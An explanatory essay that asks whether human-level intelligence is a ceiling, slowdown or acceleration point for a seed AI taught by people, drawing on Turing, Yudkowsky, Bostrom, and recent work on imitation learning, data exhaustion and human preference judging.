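# Is human-level intelligence a special point for an AI that humans build and teach?

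## Seed AI, its human teachers, and what "special" could mean

A seed AI is an AI that people build so that it can improve its own design. If its improvements also make it better at finding further improvements, the process is called recursive self-improvement. If that process takes machine intelligence rapidly and far past the human level, the result is usually called an intelligence explosion. People will design the first seed AI and correct its mistakes, and it will learn from what people have written. Its starting level therefore depends on human ability, which raises the question of whether human level is a special point for it. Progress might stop there, slow down, or speed up sharply, or the AI might pass through that level without much change in its progress.

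### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a machine of this general kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish a program that imitates an adult mind, if none of their work had to be discarded. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the programming would be easy and the machine would learn most of what it needed through education. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, later estimated that bringing up the child machine would take some fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, less than 1% of the labour of programming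 the adult mind directly.

Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the program and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He thought this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

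Turing considered teaching the machine with rewards and punishments, but if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So the machine also needs a channel through which the teacher can tell it things directly.

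*The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* traces the 1950 paper back to a 1947 talk and a 1948 report, neither of which Turing published in his lifetime. The talk, given on 20 February (typescript *AMT/B/1* in the Turing Archive), comes closer to self-improvement than the paper does. In it, Turing imagined a machine that could modify its own instructions. After the machine had run for some time, its instructions might have changed beyond recognition, and it might be getting the desired results far more efficiently than its makers had foreseen. He compared it to a pupil who learns a good deal from a teacher and then goes well beyond those lessons through independent work.

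### The term "seed AI"

The term "seed AI" came half a century later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claimed to have invented it in a mailing-list message, *Re: AI* (1999), though he acknowledged in *Re: seed AI* that artificial life researchers might have coined it separately for something else. By his definition, a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again. It continues, with no stopping point at human level, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes able to create nanotechnology.

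A stricter definition later became common. In the version on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, a seed AI rewrites its own code "without human intervention" and probably starts with minimal intelligence. That definition excludes any system that still relies on its developers. The looser sense, an AI that people build to improve its own design, is more useful because the dispute is about the effect of relying on developers.

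### What people contribute

People shape such a system in three ways. They design its structure and learning procedure, supply its knowledge through writings and demonstrations, and judge its output by rewarding what they like and correcting what they don't. "Human teachers" here means everyone who does any of this, including people who wrote old web pages without knowing that an AI would learn from them.

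Humans can be an AI's designers, its source of knowledge and its judges, and a limit on one role doesn't automatically limit the others. The designers' own ability puts no obvious cap on what they build. In 1947 Turing expected the Automatic Computing Engine, which he was helping to design, to do the work of about 10,000 "computers", then the job title of people who calculated by hand. A system that learns only from what people have written, however, has nothing left to copy once it has absorbed all of it. Human judgement can probably take a system further than human knowledge can, because many people who could never find a mathematical proof can follow one, and so can reward a pupil for work they couldn't have done themselves. But human judges stop being useful once they can't tell a good answer from a better one.

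Turing's description of learning offers a way out of that last difficulty. He called learning a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "(or some other criterion)". Winning at chess is one such criterion, because the rules determine who wins without a teacher's judgment.

### How today's language models fit

Current chatbots are built on language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers typically train one in stages, and human teachers play a different role in each.

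The model gets most of its knowledge in the first stage, imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce what people wrote or did. The model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the correct continuation more probable.

The later stages mostly use reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes instead of showing the system what to do. In one version, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Human judgement is the standard, although no person looks at most of the answers. In another version, the score comes from a verifier, which is a check that needs no human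 judge for each answer, such as a proof checker, a software test or the result of a game. People still choose the tasks and build the checks, but the model can earn a reward for a solution that none of them would have thought of.

This is fairly close to Turing's programme of education, and further from a program that rewrites its own code. Training changes the weights but not the learning procedure, which engineers wrote and which stays fixed during the run. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made this distinction in a 2002 exchange with Yudkowsky, *Re: Seed AI milestones*. He described the human brain as modifying itself while its low-level learning algorithms stay fixed, and considered this qualitatively different from other kinds of self-modification. Today's models also don't understand their own workings in the way Yudkowsky's definition requires. Their developers can only partly interpret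 the numbers that make up a trained network. Turing foresaw this, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it.

Self-improvement, so far as it exists today, is mostly indirect. AI companies use their models to write code and help with research, then train a new model, which helps build the next one. People still direct and check the work. The system that improves itself is the company together with its models, and how much of the improvement comes from the models has to be measured.

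### A bounded start and a bounded finish

Being built and taught by people does not by itself limit a system to human ability, since a student can outgrow a teacher. A toy calculation shows what would have to be true for that limit to exist.

Suppose the teacher's ability is 100 and the student's starts at 0. If the student learns only by copying, and each lesson closes half of the remaining gap, the student's ability rises to 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75 and so on, approaching 100 but never passing it. Here 100 is a ceiling, meaning a level that a given way of learning cannot pass, however long it continues.

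Now suppose the student also gains 2 points between lessons by working alone and checking the results. The sequence becomes 52, 78, 91, 97.5, 100.75, 102.75, then rises by 2 points a lesson for as long as the student keeps working. With the same starting point and teacher as before, this change in how the student learns removes the ceiling.

The second student's gains are 52, 26, 13, 6.5, 3.25 and then 2 each time, so progress slows sharply near the teacher's level but never stops. If the student's own work added 2% of its current ability instead of a flat 2 points, the gains would start to grow again once the student had learned everything the teacher could teach. These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence about AI. But the example shows that an AI that starts by learning from humans could hit a ceiling, slow down or speed up, and that predicting which requires knowing where its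 gains come from.

### Five claims

"Human level is special" can therefore mean at least five things.

1. The AI starts there. This is the weakest claim and not even quite true. Turing's child machine would start well below an adult, and a system that has read a library starts with more facts than any adult has. What holds is that the start depends on what people are able to build and teach.
2. The AI cannot pass it. A ceiling may belong to one method, such as imitation, or to every method that relies on people, and the second is a far bolder claim.
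3. The AI slows down there. This would make the human range a slow zone, in which progress is slower than before though it does not stop. A slow zone could delay an AI by months or by decades, and the word alone doesn't settle which.
4. The AI speeds up there. The usual reason is that the AI becomes able to do the work of its own developers. The crossover is the point at which it contributes as much to its own improvement as they do.
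5. Something changes in kind there. On this claim a mind above a certain level can do things that a mind below it could never do, however much time it had.

Turing explained the fifth mechanically, by comparing a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is above a critical size, the disturbance keeps growing. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory.

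If each idea leads to r further ideas on average, one idea eventually produces 1 + r + r² + … ideas, counting itself. For r below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − r), so r = 0.5 gives 2 ideas, r = 0.9 gives 10 and r = 0.99 gives 100. At r = 1 the sum has no limit. A small, smooth increase in ability can therefore produce a difference in kind. Turing put the threshold within the human range, with most people below it, which is a problem for the idea of a single "human level". He also warned that the comparison was not a convincing argument, only a recitation "tending to produce belief".

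### Which human level?

A typical adult, the best researchers in a field and the whole research community are very different standards, and an AI could pass them years apart. Which standard matters depends on the claim. A typical adult's ability is almost irrelevant to the crossover, because typical adults do not design AI systems.

An AI that equals one good researcher is still a long way from equalling the field that produced it. "No man adds very much to the body of knowledge", Turing told his audience in 1947, and he asked why anyone should expect more of a machine. Hall makes the related point that an individual commits things to long-term memory slowly, can probably store only a limited amount, and lives a short time, while the scientific community as a whole escapes these limits. But software is easy to copy. With enough hardware, developers could run thousands of copies of such an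 AI, though these may well be worth less than thousands of different researchers.

Speed further complicates the comparison. Hall calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same cost would run 1,000 times as fast and write a book in two or three hours. His figure assumes that computing power per unit of cost doubles every year; doubling every two years would give a factor of about 32. Hall distinguished speed from the ability to learn. Running faster would let a mind reach its limits sooner, but would not necessarily extend them.

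Intelligence also differs from knowledge. Knowledge is what a system has already taken in, and intelligence is its ability to learn and to solve problems that are new to it. A language model has taken in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but that is little evidence of how well it would do on a question nobody has ever answered. The distinction matters most for the idea that human teachers impose a limit. If a pupil runs out of human knowledge to learn and is no better than its teachers at discovering things, it can only continue at roughly their pace, but a more able pupil could go faster. Intelligence and knowledge are hard to measure separately in practice, because a neural network holds both in the same weights and most test scores reflect a mixture of them.

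### Four views

Four views dominate the debate.

- Human level is nothing special: it is merely where evolution had got to when people began to build computers, and an AI has no reason to linger there.
- Human teachers set a limit or a slowdown, because an AI that learns from people will find progress harder once it has used up what they know and can judge.
- Self-improvement accelerates once an AI matches its designers, since, in the 1965 argument of the mathematician I. J. Good as Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restates it, a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still.
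- Humans crossed a threshold of general learning that other animals did not, which Hall calls universality and defines as a level of learning ability from which a system can improve itself without limit.

These views are partly compatible. Someone could consistently hold that imitation slows an AI down as it approaches the level of the people it learns from, and that its progress speeds up again once it can do the work of the best AI researchers. The first and second views conflict more directly, because if learning from people slows every AI near their level, then human level is special, at least for machines that people teach.

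## The view that human level is nothing special

Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) made the most detailed early case for this view. Most of the paper is a theory of how general intelligence works, but section 3.3 considers what would happen if somebody built it. Yudkowsky denies that human level is a ceiling and sees no grounds for expecting an AI to spend long there. "Human level" here means the whole range of human ability, from the least able person to the most able.

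Yudkowsky started from a difference between two professions. AI researchers were reluctant to discuss human equivalence, let alone anything beyond it, because earlier claims to have reached it had fallen short. Evolutionary psychologists, by contrast, had learned to consider it a blunder to treat our species as the peak of evolution. He thought both attitudes could be right. Building a general intelligence may be extremely hard, but once somebody has built one, there may be no reason for it to stop at our level.

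### Why we would see minds like ours in any case

Evolution has run for a very long time without producing anything cleverer than people, which might suggest that people are close to the maximum. Yudkowsky answers with an observation-selection argument, which is an argument about which situations contain observers.

Suppose a species needs some minimum intelligence before it can build up knowledge quickly over the generations. Once it reaches that minimum, its knowledge grows much faster than its brain evolves. On Yudkowsky's account, the whole runaway growth of human culture took place with essentially the same brain. So the first species to reach the minimum will start doing science, and wondering about its place in nature, before evolution has made it much more intelligent. It will still be just above the minimum, whether the maximum is slightly or enormously higher.

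Bostrom (2014) makes the same point more bluntly in *Superintelligence*. He writes that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we hold that position because we got there first. He also thinks that, because human genes vary, repeated selection among embryos might eventually produce people who are on average cleverer than anyone who has yet lived. If he is right, even biological intelligence could go beyond the present human level.

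The observation-selection argument removes some evidence for a ceiling on intelligence. It can't show that much cleverer minds are possible, because a species just above the minimum for rapid cultural growth would see the same thing whether or not they were. The argument also makes human level special in one respect, because if we are just above that minimum, something important changes near our level, even if it has nothing to do with a maximum.

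Yudkowsky also argued that even if evolution had stalled, the limits on what natural selection can do with neurons would not necessarily apply to programmers working with transistors.

### The coincidence argument

Yudkowsky argued that an AI would reach human equivalence and stay there only if something blocked every way for it to improve further, all at once and at exactly the level where our species happens to be. He thought this too much of a coincidence to expect. He compared these ways to improve to liberties in the board game Go, which are the empty points next to a group of stones. A player captures the group by occupying all of them.

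Hardware is the most obvious human limit that an AI can escape. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the chips of 2002 could already execute billions of sequential steps a second. An AI can also acquire more hardware. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that the capacity of the prefrontal cortex, adjusted for body size, grew sixfold in the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. He grants that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware, so a sixfold gain in computing power could be worth much less than the comparison suggests.

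An AI could also have access to its own code. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who draws a picture one pixel at a time, because people have no sense for code like those they have for shapes and sounds. Developers could perhaps give an AI such a sense, and it might then program better than people while still being worse at most other things. AIs might also pass thoughts and skills directly to each other, whereas people have to talk.

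From these differences he also concluded that "human-equivalent AI" is a kind of chimera. He thought an AI well below us or well above us could exist for a long time, but one that matched our abilities across the board would be an unlikely accident. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, the editors of *Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred that phrase to "human-level intelligence", partly because people are much better at some tasks than at others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper on the habit of ranking minds along a single line, uses the inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition of narrow AI as an example. Such a system does one thing as well as a person or better, yet the usual ranking puts it below us because it can do so little else.

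The unevenness is real, but it doesn't support everything Yudkowsky used it to argue. An AI may pass people at arithmetic in one decade and at scientific judgement many decades later. Even if no single ability pauses at our level, the period in which the AI is better than us at some things and worse at others could be very long. The claim that AI will spend little time in the human range is therefore about one ability at a time, or about some overall score.

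He says that nobody has given grounds for expecting AI to stay at human level for long, which only puts the burden of proof on those who expect it to. His stronger claim, that a lasting human-equivalent AI is implausible, holds only if the coincidence argument works.

### Stages of development

Yudkowsky did not expect an early seed AI to be any good at improving itself. He set out four stages in the balance between the AI's work and its programmers' work:

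1. The AI improves code only in the way an optimizing compiler does. (A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and an optimizing one makes them run faster without redesigning the program.) With its help, a programmer achieves no more than with ordinary tools.
2. The AI understands a few of its own components and improves them, but this adds little to what the programmers do.
3. The AI does a significant share of the work, while nearly all overall progress still comes from the programmers' creativity.
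4. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time for it.

He explained that the list stops at the fourth stage because the next step was taboo in the field. He still named that step, the crossover, after which the AI contributes more than the programmers do.

A separate scale describes whether one improvement leads to another. A compiler applies its fixed routines and then has no more improvements to make. A somewhat better AI can find more by searching for longer, but each equal gain takes exponentially more computing power. At a later stage, the AI always has some improvement available, but only the programmers' changes open up new kinds of improvement. At the last stage, the AI's own changes sometimes do that too.

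Yudkowsky compared open-ended improvement to climbing a ladder. Progress can continue without the programmers if, from each rung, the AI can see enough improvements to reach the next one. He later identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI gets by using its intelligence to improve itself. Some people object that the idea is circular. He replies that the AI need not improve its intelligence all at once, as if it were a single thing, because it can work on the simpler processes underneath, as an engineer would.

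He conceded that the programmers dominate the process entirely in the early stages, and that nobody can count on an unintelligent program to bootstrap itself into an intelligent one. He thought recursive self-improvement follows from having built a seed AI and is not a shortcut to building one. He did not know where open-ended improvement begins or how fast progress would be afterwards. He also allowed that some basic limit might rule out any intelligence above ours, though he knew of no evidence for it.

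These concessions make a slow passage more plausible than his conclusion suggests. At the fourth stage, the AI already does the same kind of work as skilled AI developers, so it is well inside the human range at that work, but it still contributes less than they do. If the two contributions simply add up, total progress is less than twice what the developers would manage alone. Until the crossover, the AI therefore moves through the human range at something like the pace of human research. That might be quick, but the coincidence argument gives no reason to think so.

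### Bostrom's version

Bostrom made the argument famous by comparing AI to a train that is likely to "swoosh right by" Humanville Station. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he imagined AI taking many years of hard work to get from mouse level to chimpanzee level, more years to match a "village idiot", and then only moments to pass the physicist Ed Witten.

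The book is more careful. Bostrom defines a human baseline, which is the ability of a representative adult in 2014 with the information and tools available in a developed country. Far above it he puts a civilization baseline, the combined ability of all humanity. He then treats the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom admits that the formula is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure both.

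Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might fall at the human baseline. One missing insight might have been holding back progress. Hardware might be cheap enough to run the finished program many times over. There may also be a "content overhang", a stock of human writing that the AI has not yet absorbed. He considers it very unsafe to assume that recalcitrance rises as a system gets better, which would make the step from human level to superhuman level the hardest.

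His example is a program that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed. It thinks faster and remembers more than an adult but knows much less, so it might be about as good as a person at solving problems in general. Within a few weeks it masters everything in the Library of Congress, which makes it at least weakly superintelligent.

Bostrom acknowledges that this only works if the AI reaches human level before it has read, or at least absorbed, what people have written. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one reader asked why a machine that reads so fast wouldn't have already read most of the internet while learning to read. The same reader doubted that developers would leave cheap hardware unused if more of it helped. Another participant suggested that less intelligent systems might be unable to use text at all, so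 that the ability arrives suddenly, but added that somebody would then have to explain the jump.

The objectors were right about language models, as far as text is concerned. These models learn from human writing at the start of their training, when they can do very little else. On the way to human level, they largely use up the text that was supposed to help an AI quickly surpass us. This doesn't prove that progress will slow, but it removes one of Bostrom's better reasons for thinking that it won't.

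That makes his case depend more on its other parts. A reader's step-by-step reconstruction in *Superintelligence 6* cites pages for some steps, but not for the assumption that effort will stay high relative to recalcitrance between human level and the crossover. The loss of the content overhang would matter most in that interval.

### The independence condition

The coincidence argument depends heavily on the assumption that the limits on AI are unrelated to the limits on people. If possible limits were spread evenly over a scale of 100 units, and people occupied two of those units, any one limit would have a 2% chance of falling in the human range. If an AI had three routes to further improvement, with independent limits, the chance that all three limits fell in that range would be 0.02³, or eight in a million.

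If there is also a 10% chance that the three limits share a cause that puts them all in the human range, the chance that the AI gets stuck there rises to slightly over 10%, nearly all of it from the shared cause. Making the human range narrower, or adding a fourth independent route, hardly changes the figure. (How narrow the range is is disputed. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the usual argument that it must be tiny because human brains are so alike.) The coincidence argument is therefore no stronger than the case against a shared cause, and there are some obvious candidates for such a cause in an AI that people build and teach.

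The first candidate is human design, most clearly in what Bostrom calls whole brain emulation, a program that copies a particular person's brain. Such a program would start at human level because it copies a human, and Bostrom expects it to inherit some of that person's limits on memory. But copying a human would not keep it at that level. Bostrom expects further progress to become easier at that point, at least for a while. The first emulation is difficult largely because it requires scanning a brain and interpreting the images, whereas improving it is a software problem. Programmers could, for example, add neurons to some region and see what happens.

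For an AI that people design from scratch, the connection is looser. Its programmers might run out of ideas, and by Yudkowsky's account their ideas drive almost all of its early progress. But there is no particular reason this would happen just when the AI becomes as clever as they are. They could get stuck when it is far below their level, as AI programmers did for much of the field's history, or when it is far above.

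Human data is a more serious candidate, because it is a record of human ability. *Human all too human* argues that teaching an AI everything we know might produce human-level intelligence, but that going further would require it to explore and check the results against reality. Others, such as *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?*, deny that copying people confines a model to their level. But the position of the limit they disagree about would depend on us, as would that of a limit set by human judgement.

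Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI whose programmers would help it form its concepts at first, but he thought that a permanent role for them would be unhealthy and would produce pathologies in the AI. Independence was a fairly reasonable assumption for that kind of machine, but it is much less reasonable for one that learns by predicting what people wrote.

### A permanent limit and a temporary slowdown

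The case against a ceiling doesn't depend heavily on the routes past human level being independent, because a permanent limit requires every route to be closed. Even if human writing runs out and human judges can't keep up, developers can still run the AI faster or in more copies. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that synchronise so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. He points out that copying can be expensive. A million dollars could multiply a program that runs on one personal computer by thousands, but a program that needs a supercomputer would cost far more to scale up. Still, a shortage of human text doesn't explain why faster chips, better algorithms and answers checked by a verifier would all stop helping too, so anyone who believes in a permanent limit has to explain each of these.

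A temporary slowdown requires much less, because only one source of progress has to run out. Suppose an AI gains 10 points of ability a year, 8 from absorbing what people know and 2 from everything else, and the human range is 20 points wide. If both sources continue, the AI crosses the range in two years. If it runs out of human knowledge to absorb as it enters the range, the crossing takes ten years. That timing would not require a coincidence, because a source of progress that consists of human knowledge is likely to run out somewhere near human ability.

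So Yudkowsky's claim that there were no grounds for expecting AI to stay long in the human range was fair in 2002, but it is harder to defend for AI that learns from human examples. How long such an AI would stay there depends on how much of its progress came from those examples and how fast its other sources of progress grow. If the 2 points in the example doubled every year, crossing the human range would take between three and four years instead of ten.

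## The view that human teachers set a limit or a slowdown

Most of the researchers who make this case do not expect AI to stop at human level. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that copying people is probably not enough to produce superhuman ability, that human data doesn't include what nobody has discovered yet, and that human judges cap the performance of the systems they judge. But these limits apply to particular ways of learning, and Silver and Sutton, who both work on reinforcement learning, expect an AI that learns from its own experience to get past them.

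### Imitation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Let p(x) be the probability that a human writer continues with x, and q(x) the probability that the model assigns to x. In the first stage of training, the training program tries to reduce the model's average loss, −Σ p(x) log q(x), which is high when the model gave a low probability to what people actually wrote. The loss has two parts:

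−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) ÷ q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of human writing, which measures how unpredictable that writing would be even to a reader who knew all the probabilities. Training can't change this entropy. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q), between the human distribution p and the model's distribution q. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. Reducing the loss therefore means moving the model's distribution closer to the human one.

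Suppose each continuation gets a score s(x), such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If we sample from the model's probabilities without altering them, its average score is Σ q(x)s(x). When q = p, this equals Σ p(x)s(x), the average score of the human sources. For example, if 70% of the people who answer a question in the training text get it right, a perfect imitator will also get it right 70% of the time, and more training of the same kind won't raise that rate.

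The relevant sources are the people who would have written the text in that context. If the prompt looks like the start of a specialist's article, a perfect imitator matches specialists, not the general public. The result also depends on sampling answers with the probabilities the model gives them. A program that always gave the model's most probable answer would get this question right every time, but it would always fail a question on which most people make the same mistake. Experiments are needed to show whether models outperform their human sources in this way.

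Silver and Sutton make a weaker claim than the formula might suggest. They write that imitation alone "likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas. They also say that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but give no figures.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, do give figures. They use a standard estimate of how a language model's loss depends on C, the computing power that goes into training it:

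loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More computing can't remove the 1.7, which corresponds roughly to the entropy of the text. The rest shrinks by about 30% for each tenfold increase in C, so halving it takes almost 90 times as much computing. Gundlach and colleagues say returns diminish because the models are learning to imitate a fixed distribution of human text, and as they get closer to it, larger models pick up only narrower and rarer abilities. They therefore expect cheap models to nearly catch up with expensive ones. But they also say that AI can far exceed people, and they are unsure whether their model of diminishing returns still applies when an AI learns through reinforcement or from data it generates itself.

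This slow zone may not lie at human level. The curve flattens as the model approaches perfect prediction of human text, which is much harder than writing it. The formula doesn't give the point on the curve where a model would write as well as a typical adult or the best researchers.

### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky based his reply on this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). GPT is a series of language models from OpenAI. He asked readers to imagine having to predict the next word of everything on the internet, and to consider whether that task requires no more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had.

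He thought it plainly doesn't. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. The writer can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A predictor sees 8,633 first and has to factor it. For primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on today's computers. The results section of a scientific paper is similar, because its writers ran the experiment and the predictor has to work out what happened.

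Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to human error. Someone who knew you well enough to predict exactly which mistakes you would make could play you convincingly on stage, mistakes included, without being as prone to making them.

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of chess games between copies of Stockfish, a program that plays better than any person. If people post those games online, a model that has learned superhuman chess will predict the moves better than one that hasn't. The post claims only that human authorship of the internet doesn't rule out superhuman play, not that a language model would actually learn it. Thinking that human authorship does rule it out seems to be a common mistake. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* also argues against it, and its author admits to having been confused about the point for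 a long time.

This is consistent with the calculation that a perfect imitator scores the same as the text it imitates. In the list of primes, every line of the text is correct, even though its writers could never have factored the larger numbers themselves. A perfect imitator would have to factor them just to match the text's score. The same applies wherever the writers had an advantage that the predictor lacks, such as an experiment, a chess engine or a week to revise. The predictor argument therefore refutes the claim that imitation can never take an AI beyond the abilities of the people it imitates.

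However, any model that people could build would fall far short of a perfect imitator. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader objected that we can infer very little from a task's difficulty about what a system with limited resources will learn from it. For example, trying to predict winning lottery numbers doesn't show that someone is brilliant at it. The commenter thought that a model would have to use its resources sparingly, and that copying the thinking behind someone's systematic errors is often the way to predict them with the least computation. Such a model might end up thinking much as people do. Yudkowsky replied that he was only rebutting the argument that training on human text can't make an AI smarter than the text, and the commenter agreed that this argument is wrong.

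An invented example shows how weak the pressure to go beyond the writers could be. Suppose one word fragment in a million belongs to a list of large primes, and a model that can't factor has an extra loss of 10 on each of those fragments. Learning to factor would reduce its average loss by only 0.00001, and no model can get that average below 1.7. A model with limited capacity would learn almost anything else first. The predictor argument therefore doesn't rule out a slowdown. It may even be a reason to expect one, because once a model has learned what people can write without much effort, much of what remains is rare or very hard.

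The dispute also matters less than it did. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post wrote that the question of what a model could learn purely from predicting human text had become academic by 2024, because developers were also using several other kinds of training. How capable today's models can become depends more on what those other methods can achieve.

### What people know and what nobody knows

An AI can copy what people already know, but anything beyond that has to be discovered. Silver and Sutton point out that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are by definition missing from human data. They also argue that most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong AI has already been used or soon will be.

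Suppose an AI uses 1 unit of resources to learn an item that people can teach it and 20 units to discover an item that nobody knows. It has 100 units a day, and people can teach it 1,000 items, which it learns in 10 days. Discovering the next 1,000 items takes 20,000 units, or 200 days. Progress drops from 100 items a day to 5 but doesn't stop, so in this example running out of human teaching causes a slowdown and doesn't set a limit.

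The AI in this example slows down relative to its own past, but not necessarily relative to people, who also have to work to make discoveries.

Computer scientists can partly gauge how much harder discovery is in practice by measuring the information a model receives. When a model learns by prediction, it gets a correction on every word fragment. When a verifier marks a whole answer right or wrong, the model gets at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, however long the answer was. If it succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, it gets about 0.08 bits per attempt. Turing objected to teaching by rewards and punishments alone for this reason. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that moving from prediction to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of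 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Those factors probably overstate the difference in resources needed, because some bits of information are far more useful than others. Learning that a proof works may be more useful than learning which of two synonyms an author preferred. Still, the difference is in the direction we would expect from the knowledge argument.

Samadi and Schuppert (2025), in *Flexible Swarm Learning May Outpace Foundation Models in Essential Tasks*, come closest to claiming a general ceiling. They consider problems like intensive care, where a patient may have a combination of conditions no doctor has seen before. In their view, learning algorithms can only interpolate between the cases in their data, and need prior knowledge to go further. If people supply this knowledge, the AI "can never surpass human expertise", since people must already know which features matter. If the AI finds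 the features itself, it can't be certain they hold for new cases. Samadi and Schuppert doubt that an AI able to redesign its own algorithms would escape the problem. They also expect a slowdown, because adding data of the same kind will eventually bring only marginal improvements.

The first half of the argument doesn't work, because people can know what matters in a problem without knowing everything that follows from it. People know the rules of chess completely, yet programs that start from those rules play far better than people do. The second half is more convincing, but it applies to an AI that can't check its ideas against new observations, and a human scientist in that position would have the same difficulty.

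Silver and Sutton use a historical example to make a similar point about observation. An AI that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. They argue that people had to test their ideas against the world to get beyond each way of thinking. That is mostly right, though people can also make new discoveries from existing records. Johannes Kepler, for example, worked out the shape of planetary orbits from observations that Tycho Brahe had already recorded.

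Another reply is that an AI that knew everything people know would already be superhuman in one sense. Human experts specialise, as a commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* noted, so a system that matched each of them in their own field would be more capable than any one of them. This rules out a ceiling at the level of an individual, even a brilliant one, but not a slowdown at the level of the whole research community, where people have nothing more to teach the AI.

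The AI's breadth of knowledge could reduce the slowdown, however. Some discoveries may require only combining two facts from fields whose experts never talk to each other. Suppose 300 of the next 1,000 items in the example above are of this kind and take 2 units each. The AI then needs 14,600 units, which takes 146 days instead of 200. The slowdown would disappear entirely only if nearly every discovery were that easy.

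### When the judges can't tell

Training on human preferences stops working if the judges can't tell which of two answers is better, because their choices then carry no information about quality.

Each comparison loses most of its information well before the judges are reduced to guessing. If a judge picks the better answer with probability a, and the errors are random, one comparison supplies 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits. A judge who is right 90% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits. At 60% this falls to 0.03 bits, so developers need about 18 times as many comparisons to get the same information, and at 51% they need about 1,800 times as many. At 50% no number of comparisons will help. On this account, the progress of an AI that depends on human judges slows and then stops.

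Judges can also do more harm than good. If they consistently prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one they don't understand, more comparisons will only train the AI to be persuasive.

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that human feedback "may no longer" be informative enough as models approach human-level ability in some domains, and they ask how a model can keep improving once it is as good as its supervisors. They propose that models generate their own training data, evaluate the results and learn from them without continuous human supervision. But replacing a human judge with a model helps only if the model can tell good answers from bad ones, or has a verifier that can.

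Silver and Sutton say that relying on human judges usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", because the AI can't discover a strategy whose value its raters fail to appreciate. They attribute this limit to prejudgement, in which an expert rates a proposal without seeing what happens when somebody tries it. An expert who rates cake recipes by reading them will reject a strange one that would have tasted wonderful. Somebody who eats the cake can reward it without knowing anything about baking.

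This distinction answers much of the judgement argument, because people can often recognise a good result even when they couldn't have told that the plan would produce it. But some results take much longer to arrive than others. Baking a cake takes an hour, whereas an AI that proposed ways to slow global warming, another of Silver and Sutton's examples, might wait years for carbon dioxide measurements to show whether it was right. Judging by results therefore removes the ceiling where people or instruments can measure the outcome, but it removes the slowdown only where they can measure it quickly.

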